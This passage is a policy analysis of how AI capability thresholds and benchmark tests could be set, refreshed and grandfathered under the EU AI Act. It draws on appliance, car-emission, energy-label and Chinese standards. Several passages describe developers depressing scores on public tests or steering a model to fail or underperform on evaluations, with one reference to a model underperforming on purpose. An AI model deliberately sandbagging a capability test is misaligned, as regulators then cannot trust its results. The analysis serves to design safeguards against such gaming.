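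1. **The authority chooses the benchmarks.** They should be widely accepted, test general abilities, be public if developers have to run them, and be cheap to run (roughly, under $1,000 and three days of one person's work). They should not be saturated, which the study defines as the top three models scoring within one percentage point of the ceiling. It suggests MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5, HumanEval, and subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering.
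2. **A statistical method sets the weights.** The authority collects scores from many models and uses principal components analysis to combine them into one weighted sum. In a trial with 33 models and the first four benchmarks, this sum captured 69% of the variation in scores.
3. **A reference model sets the cut score.** The authority picks a model that it considers to be on the border of the regulated group, and that model's combined score becomes the cut score.
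4. **Developers test in stages.** A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The next stage requires 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both stages take the expensive tests. The percentages are illustrative.
5. **The authority updates everything every six months.** It removes saturated benchmarks, raises the cut score as the leading models improve, and revises the protocol. Some models then drop out of the regulated group.

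The trial's formula takes each benchmark score as a fraction. It multiplies GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MMLU-Pro by 2.60, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then adds the four results and subtracts 5.25.

The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gave a cut score of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached that score. If the reference had been o1-preview, an early version of a stronger OpenAI model, only two would have reached the resulting cut score. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the statistics, and the paper leaves that choice to the authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds.

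This is honest, but it means the method can't identify the most advanced models. The authority has to decide which they are first, then use the formula to apply that decision consistently to new models. The choice would certainly be disputed. In the trial, Mistral Large, from France's best-known AI company, fell just below the line, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have put it over.

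The authors call the method robust because dropping any one benchmark barely changes the ranking. Their correlations imply that dropping one reverses the order of 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models. That is a good result for research, but for a legal test it matters whether those pairs are near the cut score, where a reversal could impose or remove a duty.

Running the tests is harder than the formula suggests. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a higher MATH-level-5 score than o1-preview, which is almost certainly wrong and may come from the statistical estimates used to fill a few gaps in the data. The paper presents the trial as a proof of concept with known failures, so these errors don't refute the method, but they do show that an authority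 would have to run or check the tests itself.

Staged testing also lets a developer avoid the duties by pushing its model's MMLU-Pro score below 65%, which is easy because the questions are public. The study proposes banning training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and letting the authority's result override the developer's if the authority got much better performance using the same method. That would work only if the authority also tested some of the models whose developers report that they failed the first stage.

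In the trial, the four benchmarks had nearly equal weights after adjusting for the spread of their scores. The study therefore also offers a simpler version, which puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a plain average. This version seems better for a law because it loses little accuracy and a developer or judge can check it with a calculator.

### How the benchmarks have aged

The study, published in October 2025, said that MMLU-Pro might already be almost saturated and that HumanEval plausibly was. In its own data from early 2025, the best model scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH-level-5.

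GPQA-diamond had more room for improvement, with a best score of 71.7%, but by December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored about 92%. GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, so chance alone would typically move a score at that level by about two points. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty checks. The remaining benchmark, MLE-Bench, uses past competitions from the website Kaggle, where many entrants have published their solutions.

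Three models that all scored 92% on GPQA-diamond would be indistinguishable on that benchmark, but under the study's definition it wouldn't count as saturated until they reached 99%. If more than 1% of the answer key is wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will score below 99%. The study lets the regulator lower the assumed ceiling in such cases, so in practice an official would decide when each benchmark had expired.

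The combined score also has a ceiling of 4.90, which a model would reach with perfect results on all four benchmarks. In the trial, the nine models at or above the cut score ranged from 0.99 to 3.11. Models that scored between 95% and 98% on each benchmark would fall between 4.39 and 4.70, so the authority would have a much narrower range of scores for separating the most advanced models from those just behind them.

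This makes the six-monthly updates the most important part of the proposal. On that schedule, the authority would have made its second update in October 2026 and probably replaced most of the original benchmarks by then. Even six months may be too long, because if the length of the tasks that leading models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples between updates.

### Static and dynamic reference

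A law that relies on an outside organisation's test has to specify which version counts. A *static reference* adopts a particular version, such as "Time Horizon 1 as METR published it in 2025", and later versions have no legal effect until an official adopts them. A *dynamic reference* adopts whatever version is current, such as "METR's latest time-horizon suite".

The main objection to dynamic reference is that it lets the test-maker legislate. If the invented law with a cut score of 180 minutes had referred to METR's latest suite, it would have begun to cover GPT-5 in January 2026, when METR changed its tasks and the model's result rose past 180 minutes. Researchers at a non-profit would have imposed a legal duty on OpenAI, without a vote or public consultation, while trying to improve a research tool.

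Some dynamic references are less obvious. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes one in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The draft let a developer avoid repeating some safety work on a modified model if the model scored no higher than the original on every "state-of-the-art" benchmark of general ability. Anyone whose new benchmark became widely accepted could have added to the legal test. The submission proposed that the modified model should have to meet this condition only in a majority of relevant benchmark categories.

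The JRC trial's data list the reference model only as "gpt-4o", without a date, although OpenAI has used that name for several successive versions. If a regulation identified its reference model this way, the company could change the legal cut score by updating its own product, so the regulation has to name a specific, dated version.

Defenders of dynamic reference reply that the legislature still makes the important decision. If the statute sets the threshold at three hours in programming, the test-maker only works out how to measure it. This is a good answer when the law defines the ability well, but a weaker one when the definition is as open as the EU's. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the AI Act already leaves private actors to make key decisions about what systemic risk means. Even with a good definition, measuring involves some discretion. Reasonable ways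 of converting the 180-minute cut score gave results both above and below GPT-5's score.

Another reply is that an independent test-maker writes its test for its own purposes, so nobody has given it power over a particular company. American state courts have split over a similar argument about licensing laws that require a degree from a school approved by a private accrediting body. This reply gets weaker once a law depends on the test, because the test-maker then knows that its choices have legal effects, and developers have a reason to lobby it.

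A government can avoid the problem by approving each version. US federal agencies have to do this when they adopt an outside standard in a regulation, because the reference covers only the approved edition. But this delays updates. Some American workplace-safety rules still refer to industry standards from the 1960s, while an AI test may be useless within a year.

Static reference still seems right for new tasks and new cut scores, if the regulator has to consider each new version by a fixed deadline. Removing broken tasks is different, because the legal result is less accurate for as long as they stay in the test. A law could let the test-maker remove a faulty task immediately and adjust the cut score by a published formula, while requiring official approval for anything new.

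### The Commission's power to update

In the EU, the authority to make these changes belongs mainly to the Commission. Under Article 51(3) of the Act, as it appears in the Commission's online edition, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary. A delegated act is a regulation through which the Commission changes limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this provision as a duty to update. However, "when necessary" leaves the Commission a lot of room to decide when that duty applies.

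The power covers the thresholds in Article 51, not the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3. The Commission can therefore change the compute figure, and it can probably add a benchmark with a cut score, but only the legislature could replace the definition's threshold, which moves with the frontier, with a fixed one. The Act has no formula that would update the compute figure automatically, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so officials have to change it themselves.

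The Commission can't change the test quickly by delegated act, because the European Parliament and the governments of the member states have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If the Commission updated the test every six months, it would spend at least half of each cycle waiting, unless both told it early that they had no objection. It could instead put only the method into the delegated act and let its AI Office maintain the list of benchmarks. That would be faster, but a court might then have to decide whether the Commission could delegate so much of its power.

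The Commission has a scientific panel of independent experts that advises it on how to classify and evaluate models, according to the European Commission, so the panel could oversee the choice of benchmarks. Staffing may be a tighter limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice had called for 100.

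### Why the figure is still 10^25

Negotiators agreed on the compute figure in December 2023. Three years later, the Commission has not changed it, although many of the people involved want it higher.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the figure and giving developers a way to contest their classification. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters of that chapter of the Code asked the Commission to act because they thought the figure might soon cover many models behind the frontier. They suggested several tools, including a new figure, a fast procedure for contesting it, thresholds based on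 capabilities, and enforcement priorities that focus on risks specific to the frontier.

The industry submission asked the Commission to raise the compute threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It also wanted a capability test as an optional alternative to compute, arguing that benchmarks saturate and change too often to provide legal certainty. The concern is reasonable, but an optional test would mostly help companies, because a developer would choose it only when it gave the developer a better result.

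In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study from the JRC's collection, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the threshold regularly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they also recommended a threshold of 10^26, and that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, growth in training compute would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months. To keep the same distance from the frontier as in December 2023, the threshold would already have to be about 6 × 10^26.

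That calculation is correct only for a frontier-relative threshold. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 today. To keep the threshold fixed at that ability, the Commission would have to lower the compute figure by a factor of 27, whereas the frontier-relative threshold requires raising it by a factor of about 64. People who worry that a higher figure would let dangerous models escape regulation are often assuming a fixed threshold, which the EU doesn't have.

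They still have a point about timing. If the Commission raised the threshold now, it would have to designate any exceptionally capable model that fell below the new figure, and it has put off writing the detailed criteria for doing so. Letting developers contest the classification is less risky, because each model stays covered until its developer makes a good case. Under Article 52 of the Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, a developer can already argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument if the developer doesn't substantiate it.

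A capability test could provide the evidence. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be in the systemic-risk class. On that reading, a developer's application should succeed if it proves that its model is well behind the frontier. Deciding such applications would probably be the best first use of the JRC's method, since an error would affect one application instead of the whole market. The authority would have to run the test itself, because the developer would want a low score.

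The Commission initially seemed ready to act. It planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules. LexisNexis reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed the compute review among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi described a conflict between adapting to the market and keeping the law predictable. Enforcement began in August with the old threshold.

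The delay helps companies that have already planned around 10^25, because they know which models the presumption covers. For everyone else, predictability is a weak argument for keeping an outdated number, because a published schedule of reviews would also be predictable and developers could prepare for each change.

The AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 18 November 2026 and heard a review of recent technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no decision on the threshold in its summary of the meeting. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027. If the Commission adopted a new threshold then, it would normally take effect in June at the earliest.

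## Rules for replacing a test: lessons from cars, appliances and energy labels

Governments have replaced the official tests for refrigerators, cars and washing machines while keeping the duties that depended on them in force, and some have written the procedure for replacing a test into law. These laws settle matters that the AI Act and the US order leave open, such as what triggers a change of test and how an old limit is converted into a new one. But they depend on conditions that often don't hold for AI, since appliances improve slowly and many sit right at the legal limit.

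### Adjusting the limit: US appliances

American law sets efficiency standards for household appliances, and the Department of Energy prescribes the procedures for testing them. If the Department changes a procedure, the same refrigerator may appear to use more electricity than before. Under the U.S. Code's *Test procedures*, the energy secretary must determine whether a new procedure changes the measured results and, if it does, amend the standard in the same rulemaking. The secretary uses the new procedure to measure a representative sample of products that "minimally comply" with the existing standard, and the average result becomes the new standard.

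Suppose the law limits a refrigerator to 500 kilowatt-hours a year, and a new test procedure requires opening the door more often. The Department finds five models that use almost exactly 500 under the old procedure. Under the new one they use 540, 545, 550, 555 and 560, so the limit becomes the average, 550. The limit is 10% higher, but it still requires about the same efficiency as before. Two of the five models now exceed it, so a separate clause protects models that met the old standard.

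The sample used to convert the old limit to the new test has to come from products near that limit. If opening the door during the test adds about 50 kilowatt-hours to any refrigerator's result, a model at the old limit of 500 rises by 10%, to 550, while an efficient one rises by 20%, from 250 to 300. Averaging the two increases would raise the limit by 15%, to 575, and let in refrigerators that would have failed the old test. AI regulators have the same reason to choose anchor models close to the cut score.

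This works for appliances because efficiency costs money, so manufacturers build many models that only just meet the standard. AI models don't cluster like this. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it announced old and new values for seven models. None was within 20% of the hypothetical cut score of 180 minutes, so a regulator that applied the American formula literally would have had no values to average. The model nearest the cut score was GPT-5, the one in dispute.

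A capability law might create its own cluster of models just below the cut score, because developers would have a reason to keep their scores there. Those models would be a bad sample for setting the cut score on a new version of the test. If a developer had trained its model to fail the tasks on version 1, the model would probably show more of its ability on new tasks that the developer hadn't prepared for. The new version would then look easier than it is, and the regulator would set the cut score too high.

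The statute keeps the adjustment separate from any decision to make the standard stricter, which the secretary takes under a different section. It also has a rule for tests the government doesn't write. For showerheads and taps, it names a 1989 standard from ASME, an engineering society. If ASME revises the standard and the American National Standards Institute approves the revision, the secretary must adopt it unless the new test would be unrepresentative of normal use or too burdensome. This is a compromise between static and dynamic reference, because the test-maker can force the government to decide on a revision but can't change the legal test itself. A law that relied on METR's suite could treat each new version the same way.

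The appliance timetable is far too slow for AI. The secretary has to review each procedure at least once every seven years, and must publish a notice even when deciding not to change it. A proposed change needs at least 60 days of public comment, and manufacturers then have 180 days before they must base their energy claims on the new procedure. That is at least 240 days, not counting the time to write the test or consider the comments. If the length of the tasks that leading models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will more than quadruple in 240 days.

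### Running both tests: car emissions in the EU

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. Until 2017, laboratories measured emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which dates from the 1970s. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023) puts the gap between official and real-world emissions at almost 40% in 2017. The EU replaced the NEDC with a longer, more demanding test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

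The same car usually emits more on the WLTP, so keeping the old limits would have made the law much stricter. Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP* explains that a 2014 amendment had already ruled this out by requiring "comparable stringency" under the two tests. One conversion factor for all cars would not have kept stringency comparable. The Joint Research Centre's *From NEDC to WLTP* (2017) predicted that average WLTP emissions would be 1.1 to 1.4 times the NEDC figure, depending on engine type and how much the car emitted, and that some plug-in hybrids would emit less on the WLTP.

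The EU therefore collected both values for each car during a transition lasting more than three years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) set out how this would work:

1. New types of car had to take the WLTP from September 2017, and nearly all new cars from September 2018.
2. To avoid driving every car through both tests, approval authorities used a simulation program, the "correlation tool", which calculated an NEDC result from the WLTP measurements and details such as the gear ratios.
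3. The manufacturer declared its own NEDC value. If the simulated value was no more than 4% higher, the declared value stood. Otherwise the manufacturer could accept the simulated value or ask for a physical test.
4. A random number sent about one in ten of the accepted cases to a physical test anyway. If the result was more than 4% above the declared value, the Commission raised the manufacturer's average for its whole fleet.
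5. The NEDC values decided whether a manufacturer met its target until the end of 2020. The WLTP values took over on 1 January 2021.

The random checks would suit an AI law that let developers run the official test themselves. The regulator could rerun one test in ten and, if a developer had reported too low a score, raise its other scores by the same amount. This would deter underreporting more than correcting only the score that was checked.

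Under the NEDC, which had a 4% tolerance, manufacturers typically declared values about 4% lower than they had measured, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* by the BVRLA, the British vehicle rental trade body. An AI regulator that let a developer's own score stand whenever it was within four points of the official one should expect scores about four points too low.

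An AI regulator can't copy the correlation tool. Physics connects the two car tests, so a program can use a car's weight, engine and gears to calculate how much fuel the car will burn on a different drive. Nothing comparable predicts how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. The formula that converts Epoch's capability index into METR's hours, for example, was wrong by a factor of two for Claude Opus 4. Even the car tool needed maintenance. The European Commission could release a new version every September without invalidating earlier results, and it later simplified the calculation to reduce the risk of errors.

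An AI regulator has less need for a simulation because it can run the same model on both versions of a test within days. Every copy of the model is also identical, whereas two cars from the same production line differ slightly.

Suarez and colleagues compared the two car tests using the records of 11.4 million cars registered in 2020. The cars averaged 106.7 grams per kilometre on the NEDC and 123.4 on the WLTP, a ratio of 1.157. For individual cars, the ratio ranged from about 0.8 to 1.4.

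The EU's fleet-wide target for 2025 is 15% stricter than its 2020 target, but the two are hard to compare because the test changed in between. *A Review of the European Commission's CO2 Standards Proposal* (2025), by the clean-transport research group ICCT, lists targets of 95 grams for 2020, 118 for 2021–2024 and 94 from 2025. The 2025 target is equivalent to about 81 grams on the old test. A reader who didn't know the test had changed might think the EU had relaxed its target and then restored it. A developer who followed only the cut scores of an AI test could be misled in the same way.

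### The incentive to do badly on the new test

In 2017 the Commission proposed to set the 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level. Nobody yet knew what cars would emit on the new test, the WLTP, so a percentage seemed safer than a number of grams. But higher WLTP results during the transition would give a manufacturer higher limits later. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* concluded that the Commission had unintentionally created "a huge incentive" to raise those results. The old test, the NEDC, still decided compliance until the end of 2020, so manufacturers wanted low emissions on the NEDC and high emissions on the WLTP.

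Early results suggested that manufacturers were acting on this. In 114 sets of data, the Joint Research Centre had found by 2018 that manufacturers declared WLTP values averaging 4.5% above the ones they had measured. It also found some evidence that they had set up cars differently for the two tests. The campaign group Transport & Environment obtained the Commission's papers, and its *Documents reveal* described tests in which carmakers switched off the start-stop function, which saves fuel when a car is standing still, or began with depleted batteries.

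The group calculated the possible effect using a hypothetical car that really emits 100 grams on the WLTP. Adjusting the test adds 5%, and declaring more than the measured value takes the figure to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5, which is only 6.5% below what the car really emits, so more than half of the intended reduction is lost.

Carmakers denied any trickery. Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers also have an innocent reason to declare a slightly high value, because it protects them if a later check on production cars gives a worse result. Their 2020 data confirm that manufacturers over-declared, by 4.8% on average, but they didn't measure the effect of adjusting the tests. The campaign group's example combines the two effects in full, so it is best read as a worst case.

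The group also argued that carmakers must have colluded, because a company that declared high emissions alone would expose its customers to higher taxes. This seems doubtful, since over-declaration in 2020 varied from under 2% at Hyundai and Kia to over 6% at Seat and Ford's main European company. A company also didn't need its competitors' help to get a higher target. For 2021–2024, the EU multiplied each manufacturer's old target by its own ratio of declared WLTP to NEDC emissions, adjusted for the weight of its cars. A company with a target of 95 grams and a true ratio of 1.16 would get a new target of about 110. If it declared a ratio of 1.21, it would get 115, and it could go back to declaring accurate values the following year.

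The EU partly corrected the problem. For the targets from 2025, it required manufacturers to report their measured WLTP values for 2020 and used those instead of the declared ones. The European Commission now lists the target for 2025–2029 as 93.6 grams, whereas the declared values would have made it about 98. The correction didn't apply to 2021–2024, and measured values can still be too high if somebody has adjusted the car. Suarez and colleagues describe corrections for battery charge and driving speed, which should deal with depleted batteries but not a disabled start-stop system.

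AI developers' incentives would similarly reverse during a change of test. Under a law that attaches duties to high scores, a developer normally wants its model to score low. But if the regulator is using that model to set the cut score for version 2, the developer wants it to score high on version 2, because fewer models will reach a higher cut score later. In the invented three-hour law, the correct cut score on version 2 is 36. If developers raised their models' results by four points by giving them more computing time on the new version, the cut score would be 40, and the duty would begin at a horizon of about three hours and forty minutes.

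The regulator should therefore run the anchor models itself, with the same settings on both versions of the test. Open models are the safest choice because the regulator can run them on its own computers, where developers can't adjust them. It should also avoid giving each company its own conversion. The EU had some justification for separate conversions because the ratio differed between types of car and it had data on millions of cars. But an AI regulator would have only a few models from each company, and each company could influence its own result.

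### Triggers written in advance

A regulator also has to decide when to replace a test. If it decides case by case, companies can't plan and officials can keep postponing the decision. Two EU laws deal with this by specifying in advance what triggers a review.

EU energy labels rank products such as dishwashers and televisions by efficiency. As products improved, more of them reached the top classes, and the old law added A+, A++ and A+++ for some products. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* restored the A to G scale. It requires the Commission to review a label for rescaling when it expects the technology to improve further and estimates that 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B.

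The Commission then has up to 36 months to finish a study and present the results. If it rescales the label, it must set the classes so that it expects no product to qualify for class A at first and expects most models to need at least ten years to reach it. Where technology is moving faster, it must leave the top two classes empty. Suppliers provide both the old and new labels for the four months before the change, and shops have 14 working days from the official date to replace the old ones.

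This schedule assumes slow progress. At the current rate, the tasks that leading AI models can finish would double in length ten times in 36 months, to about a thousand times as long as today's. Leaving room at the top is still sound, but an AI test would have to leave room for much less than ten years of progress. Even two years would require tasks about 100 times as long as those models can finish today. If models can now finish tasks that take a person a week, the longest tasks in the test would take a person about two years.

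This trigger suits some AI thresholds better than others. An energy label exists to compare products, so it fails when most of them are in the same class. A test for a threshold set relative to the frontier also has to compare models, so it fails in the same way. The EU could require a review of such a test whenever, for example, models from three different developers score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

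If the threshold is fixed, replacing a test when it saturates would often be unnecessary, because a saturated test can still be accurate near the cut score. Better triggers would be a gap between scores on new and reused tasks, a confirmed leak, or finding that more than a set share of the answer key is wrong.

Energy labels only inform customers, so a mistimed review does limited harm. The other EU example involves a legal duty. Firms that trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil) must put certain trades through a clearing house once their positions exceed a "clearing threshold". The clearing house takes over the risk that one side fails to pay. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the Commission adopted a regulation on 14 July 2026 that sets new thresholds and adds an article on the mechanisms that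 trigger a review of them. The regulation takes effect 20 days after publication unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

The comparison is useful because a position's value can change with market prices even if the firm makes no new trades, much as a model's score can change with the test. The regulation is also a delegated act, the legal form the Commission would use to change the thresholds in Article 51 of the AI Act. The Commission could therefore add a review trigger to the compute threshold. The drafters of the Code of Practice had assumed that up to 15 companies would train a model above 10^25 operations. If the Commission had required a review once that number was exceeded, officials would have found it harder to leave the threshold unchanged for three years.

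Financial positions are much easier to monitor than AI capabilities because firms can add them up from their own records. A trigger based on a leak works only if somebody finds the leak, and a developer that benefits from it may not report it. It therefore makes sense to combine triggers with a fixed schedule.

### Monthly updates in China

China has the fastest official schedule for updating AI test questions, though it applies to content safety rather than capability. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, covers chatbots and other generative AI services for the public. It lists 31 risks in generated content, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, privacy violations and serious inaccuracy. A service meets the standard for generated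 content if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of these risks.

The standard describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the other risks. It calls for updates at least once a month to this bank and to two others of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse to answer and one of questions it should not refuse. It also calls for weekly updates to a list of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords.

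The monthly interval is weaker than it sounds. It appears in an appendix marked "for reference", and the clause doesn't specify how many questions have to change. The standard builds on a committee document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which recommended the same interval, but failing to follow a recommendation didn't affect the overall result. The document also let companies build their own question banks and run their own assessments.

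The pass mark stays at 90% whatever the questions are, and nothing in these clauses links one month's question bank to the next. Frequent updates keep the test current, but without that link they can also change the standard every month. A model that gives acceptable answers to 96% of mild questions and 80% of difficult ones scores 88% and fails if half the questions are difficult. If only a quarter are difficult, the same model scores 92% and passes. A company that writes its own questions has an obvious reason to prefer the second mix.

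The Chinese standard also suggests using the question bank to improve the model and then retesting it. This would be contamination in a capability test, but it is reasonable for content safety because the authorities want the model to learn which answers are unacceptable. However, the model may learn only how to handle the questions in the bank.

Short questions about forbidden content are also much cheaper to write than tasks that take a skilled person days to complete. A regulator could realistically replace part of a question bank every month for tests of knowledge, but might manage only one or two new versions a year for long software or laboratory tasks.

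### A refresh procedure for the three-hour law

The regulator in the invented three-hour law could borrow something from each of these systems. A procedure for moving from version 1 to version 2 might look like this:

1. The regulator starts building version 2 as soon as version 1 comes into use, because it takes months to write long tasks and time people on them.
2. The refresh begins every six months, or earlier if a published trigger occurs, such as a confirmed leak or faults in more than 2% of the tasks.
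3. For four weeks, the regulator runs both versions on anchor models that it chose in advance. Only version 1 has legal effect during this overlap.
4. The regulator applies a conversion formula that it published before the overlap, and announces the new cut score of 36 with its margin of error.
5. Developers and outside experts have 30 days to object that the regulator has misapplied the formula or that the description of the new tasks doesn't match the kind of work in the law. They can't use this period to reopen the three-hour threshold, which belongs to the legislature.
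6. Version 2 takes over on a single announced date. The regulator uses version 1 for every model submitted before that date and version 2 for every model submitted from then on.

The overlap and the objection period together take about two months, while the comment and notice periods in the appliance law take at least eight. The shorter notice seems fair because here the regulator runs the test and a developer's duties still begin at the same level of ability, whereas appliance makers need time to retest their products and change their labels. Developers would need longer if the legislature changed the threshold itself, because the change could affect models already in training.

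A single changeover date matters because a choice of tests would favour developers. A model with a four-hour horizon has about an 8% chance of falling below the cut score on each version. If its developer could take both and use the lower result, that chance could rise to as much as 15%. With a single date, a developer could still time its submission to choose a version, but it would have little idea which one suited its model because it wouldn't have seen the new tasks.

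The overlap is the hardest step to carry over from car testing to AI. With only a handful of models near the cut score, the error in linking old scores to new ones will be large. A refrigerator from five years ago still works, but a company can withdraw an AI model everywhere on the same day, so the regulator would have to secure access to its anchor models long before it needed them.

The overlap also makes the new test less secret before it has any legal effect. Carmakers knew every detail of the WLTP in advance, but this did little harm because a car still has to burn fuel to complete the drive. An AI developer whose servers receive the new tasks could prepare its next model for them. The regulator could limit the damage by running all of version 2 only on open models and testing closed models on a sample of the tasks.

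### When the old test can't be trusted

The American formula and the EU's transition both assume that the old test can still identify the products at the limit. Regulators often replace an AI test because that is no longer true. Suppose the answers to 15 of the 100 tasks on version 1 have leaked, and every anchor model has trained on them. Models that score about 50 now have horizons of around two hours instead of three. A two-hour model solves about 29 tasks on version 2, so the conversion would give a cut score of 29 instead of 36. The leak would permanently lower the threshold from a horizon of about three hours to about two, even though nobody had seen any of the new tasks.

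Car regulators had a milder version of this problem. The old NEDC test had loopholes that made emissions look low, such as allowing unrealistically light test cars, and its replacement, the WLTP, closed many of them. To keep stringency comparable, regulators therefore raised the limits, partly to make up for the lost loopholes. This was defensible because companies had planned around the old test, but it kept the law as strict as it had been for manufacturers in practice, rather than holding emissions on the road to a particular level.

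The regulator can avoid carrying over the leak's effect by timing skilled people on the new tasks and calculating the cut score directly from the three-hour definition. The cut score then depends on those times, so if they were 30% too long, the duty would begin at a horizon of about two hours and twenty minutes.

Using both methods is best when possible, because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. If the conversion gives 35 and the human times give 36, the regulator can be fairly confident in either. If they give 29 and 36, something is wrong with the old test, the timings or the anchors, and the regulator should publish the disagreement and look for the cause. Until it finds the cause, it could treat scores from 29 to 35 as inconclusive. Developers in that range would still have to notify the regulator but would not face a ban on release.

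## Earlier determinations after the test has changed

After a refresh, a regulator still has to decide what happens to the models it has already judged. Some of those will still be on sale, and a few would get a different result on the new version. *Grandfathering* means letting a determination made under the old test stand after the test has changed. The word usually describes an exemption, but a regulator can also grandfather a burden by keeping a duty in place after results on the new test suggest it shouldn't apply.

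Under a transition period, by contrast, the new rule does apply, but later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains this as time to adapt without disrupting the market. Re-testing only produces new evidence about a model, and the law still has to specify what the regulator does with it. A retroactive penalty punishes a developer for what it did while an official finding exempted it. A regulator can withdraw an old determination from next month onwards without fining anybody for last year, and it should take that approach unless the developer got the finding by deceiving the evaluators.

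How far an earlier determination can be relied on depends on why the test changed. If version 1 had saturated but was still accurate near the cut score, its results are as reliable as before. If the answers to version 1 had leaked, its results are suspect. If the legislature has moved the threshold, the earlier determination was correct under a law that is no longer in force.

### Four policies

A legislature has four main options for an old determination:

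1. It stands for good.
2. It stands until a fixed date.
3. It stands until the model changes materially.
4. The regulator always states it with its test version, and it carries no weight beyond that version.

US appliance law comes closest to letting determinations stand permanently. When the Department of Energy changes a test and converts the efficiency standard to match, the U.S. Code treats any model that was already in use and met the old standard as meeting the converted one. The clause also covers later revisions of the model that have the same efficiency, and it has no end date. It applies only to the conversion that accompanies a new test, so it doesn't protect a model from a standard that the Department has deliberately tightened.

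Permanent determinations are riskier when a single test result can be wrong by chance. In the invented three-hour law, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 8% chance of scoring below the cut score. If that happens on version 1, the model is exempt from the duty for as long as it is on sale, while the developer of an equally capable model tested on version 2 will probably face months of extra work. The first developer also has a reason to keep selling the old model instead of replacing it.

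Expiry dates limit how long such luck lasts. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars and rates them from zero to five stars, uses them because it makes its tests harder every three years. Under its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which the car was tested and the two periods after that. This is between six and nine years, though Euro NCAP tells car buyers six. It also tells them that when a rating expires, newly built cars of that model become "unrated", but cars built while the rating was valid keep it. All ratings from the same period expire together, so no carmaker gains an advantage over others that passed the same test.

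A regulator can also add expiry dates to determinations it has already issued. ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP, did this in stages for its safety ratings, according to Drive's *Five-star safety ratings at risk for Mitsubishi Triton, Nissan Navara, Toyota Prado*. Ratings from 2015 or earlier expired at the end of 2022, those from 2016 at the end of 2023, and those from 2017 at the end of 2024.

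Frequent expiry of determinations would be expensive for an AI regulator. The regulator described earlier needs about 17 people to write tasks for 24 tests a year. If every model stayed on sale for three years and needed a new determination each year, the regulator would run 72 tests a year and need about 50 people. It could avoid most of the extra testing by re-testing only models whose earlier scores were near the cut score. A model that scored 20 out of 100 on version 1 has a horizon of just over half an hour, so re-testing it would waste tasks unless the regulator suspected the model of underperforming on purpose.

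The AI Act applies a material-change rule to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, a system that is on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the recitals, the exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling identical ones.

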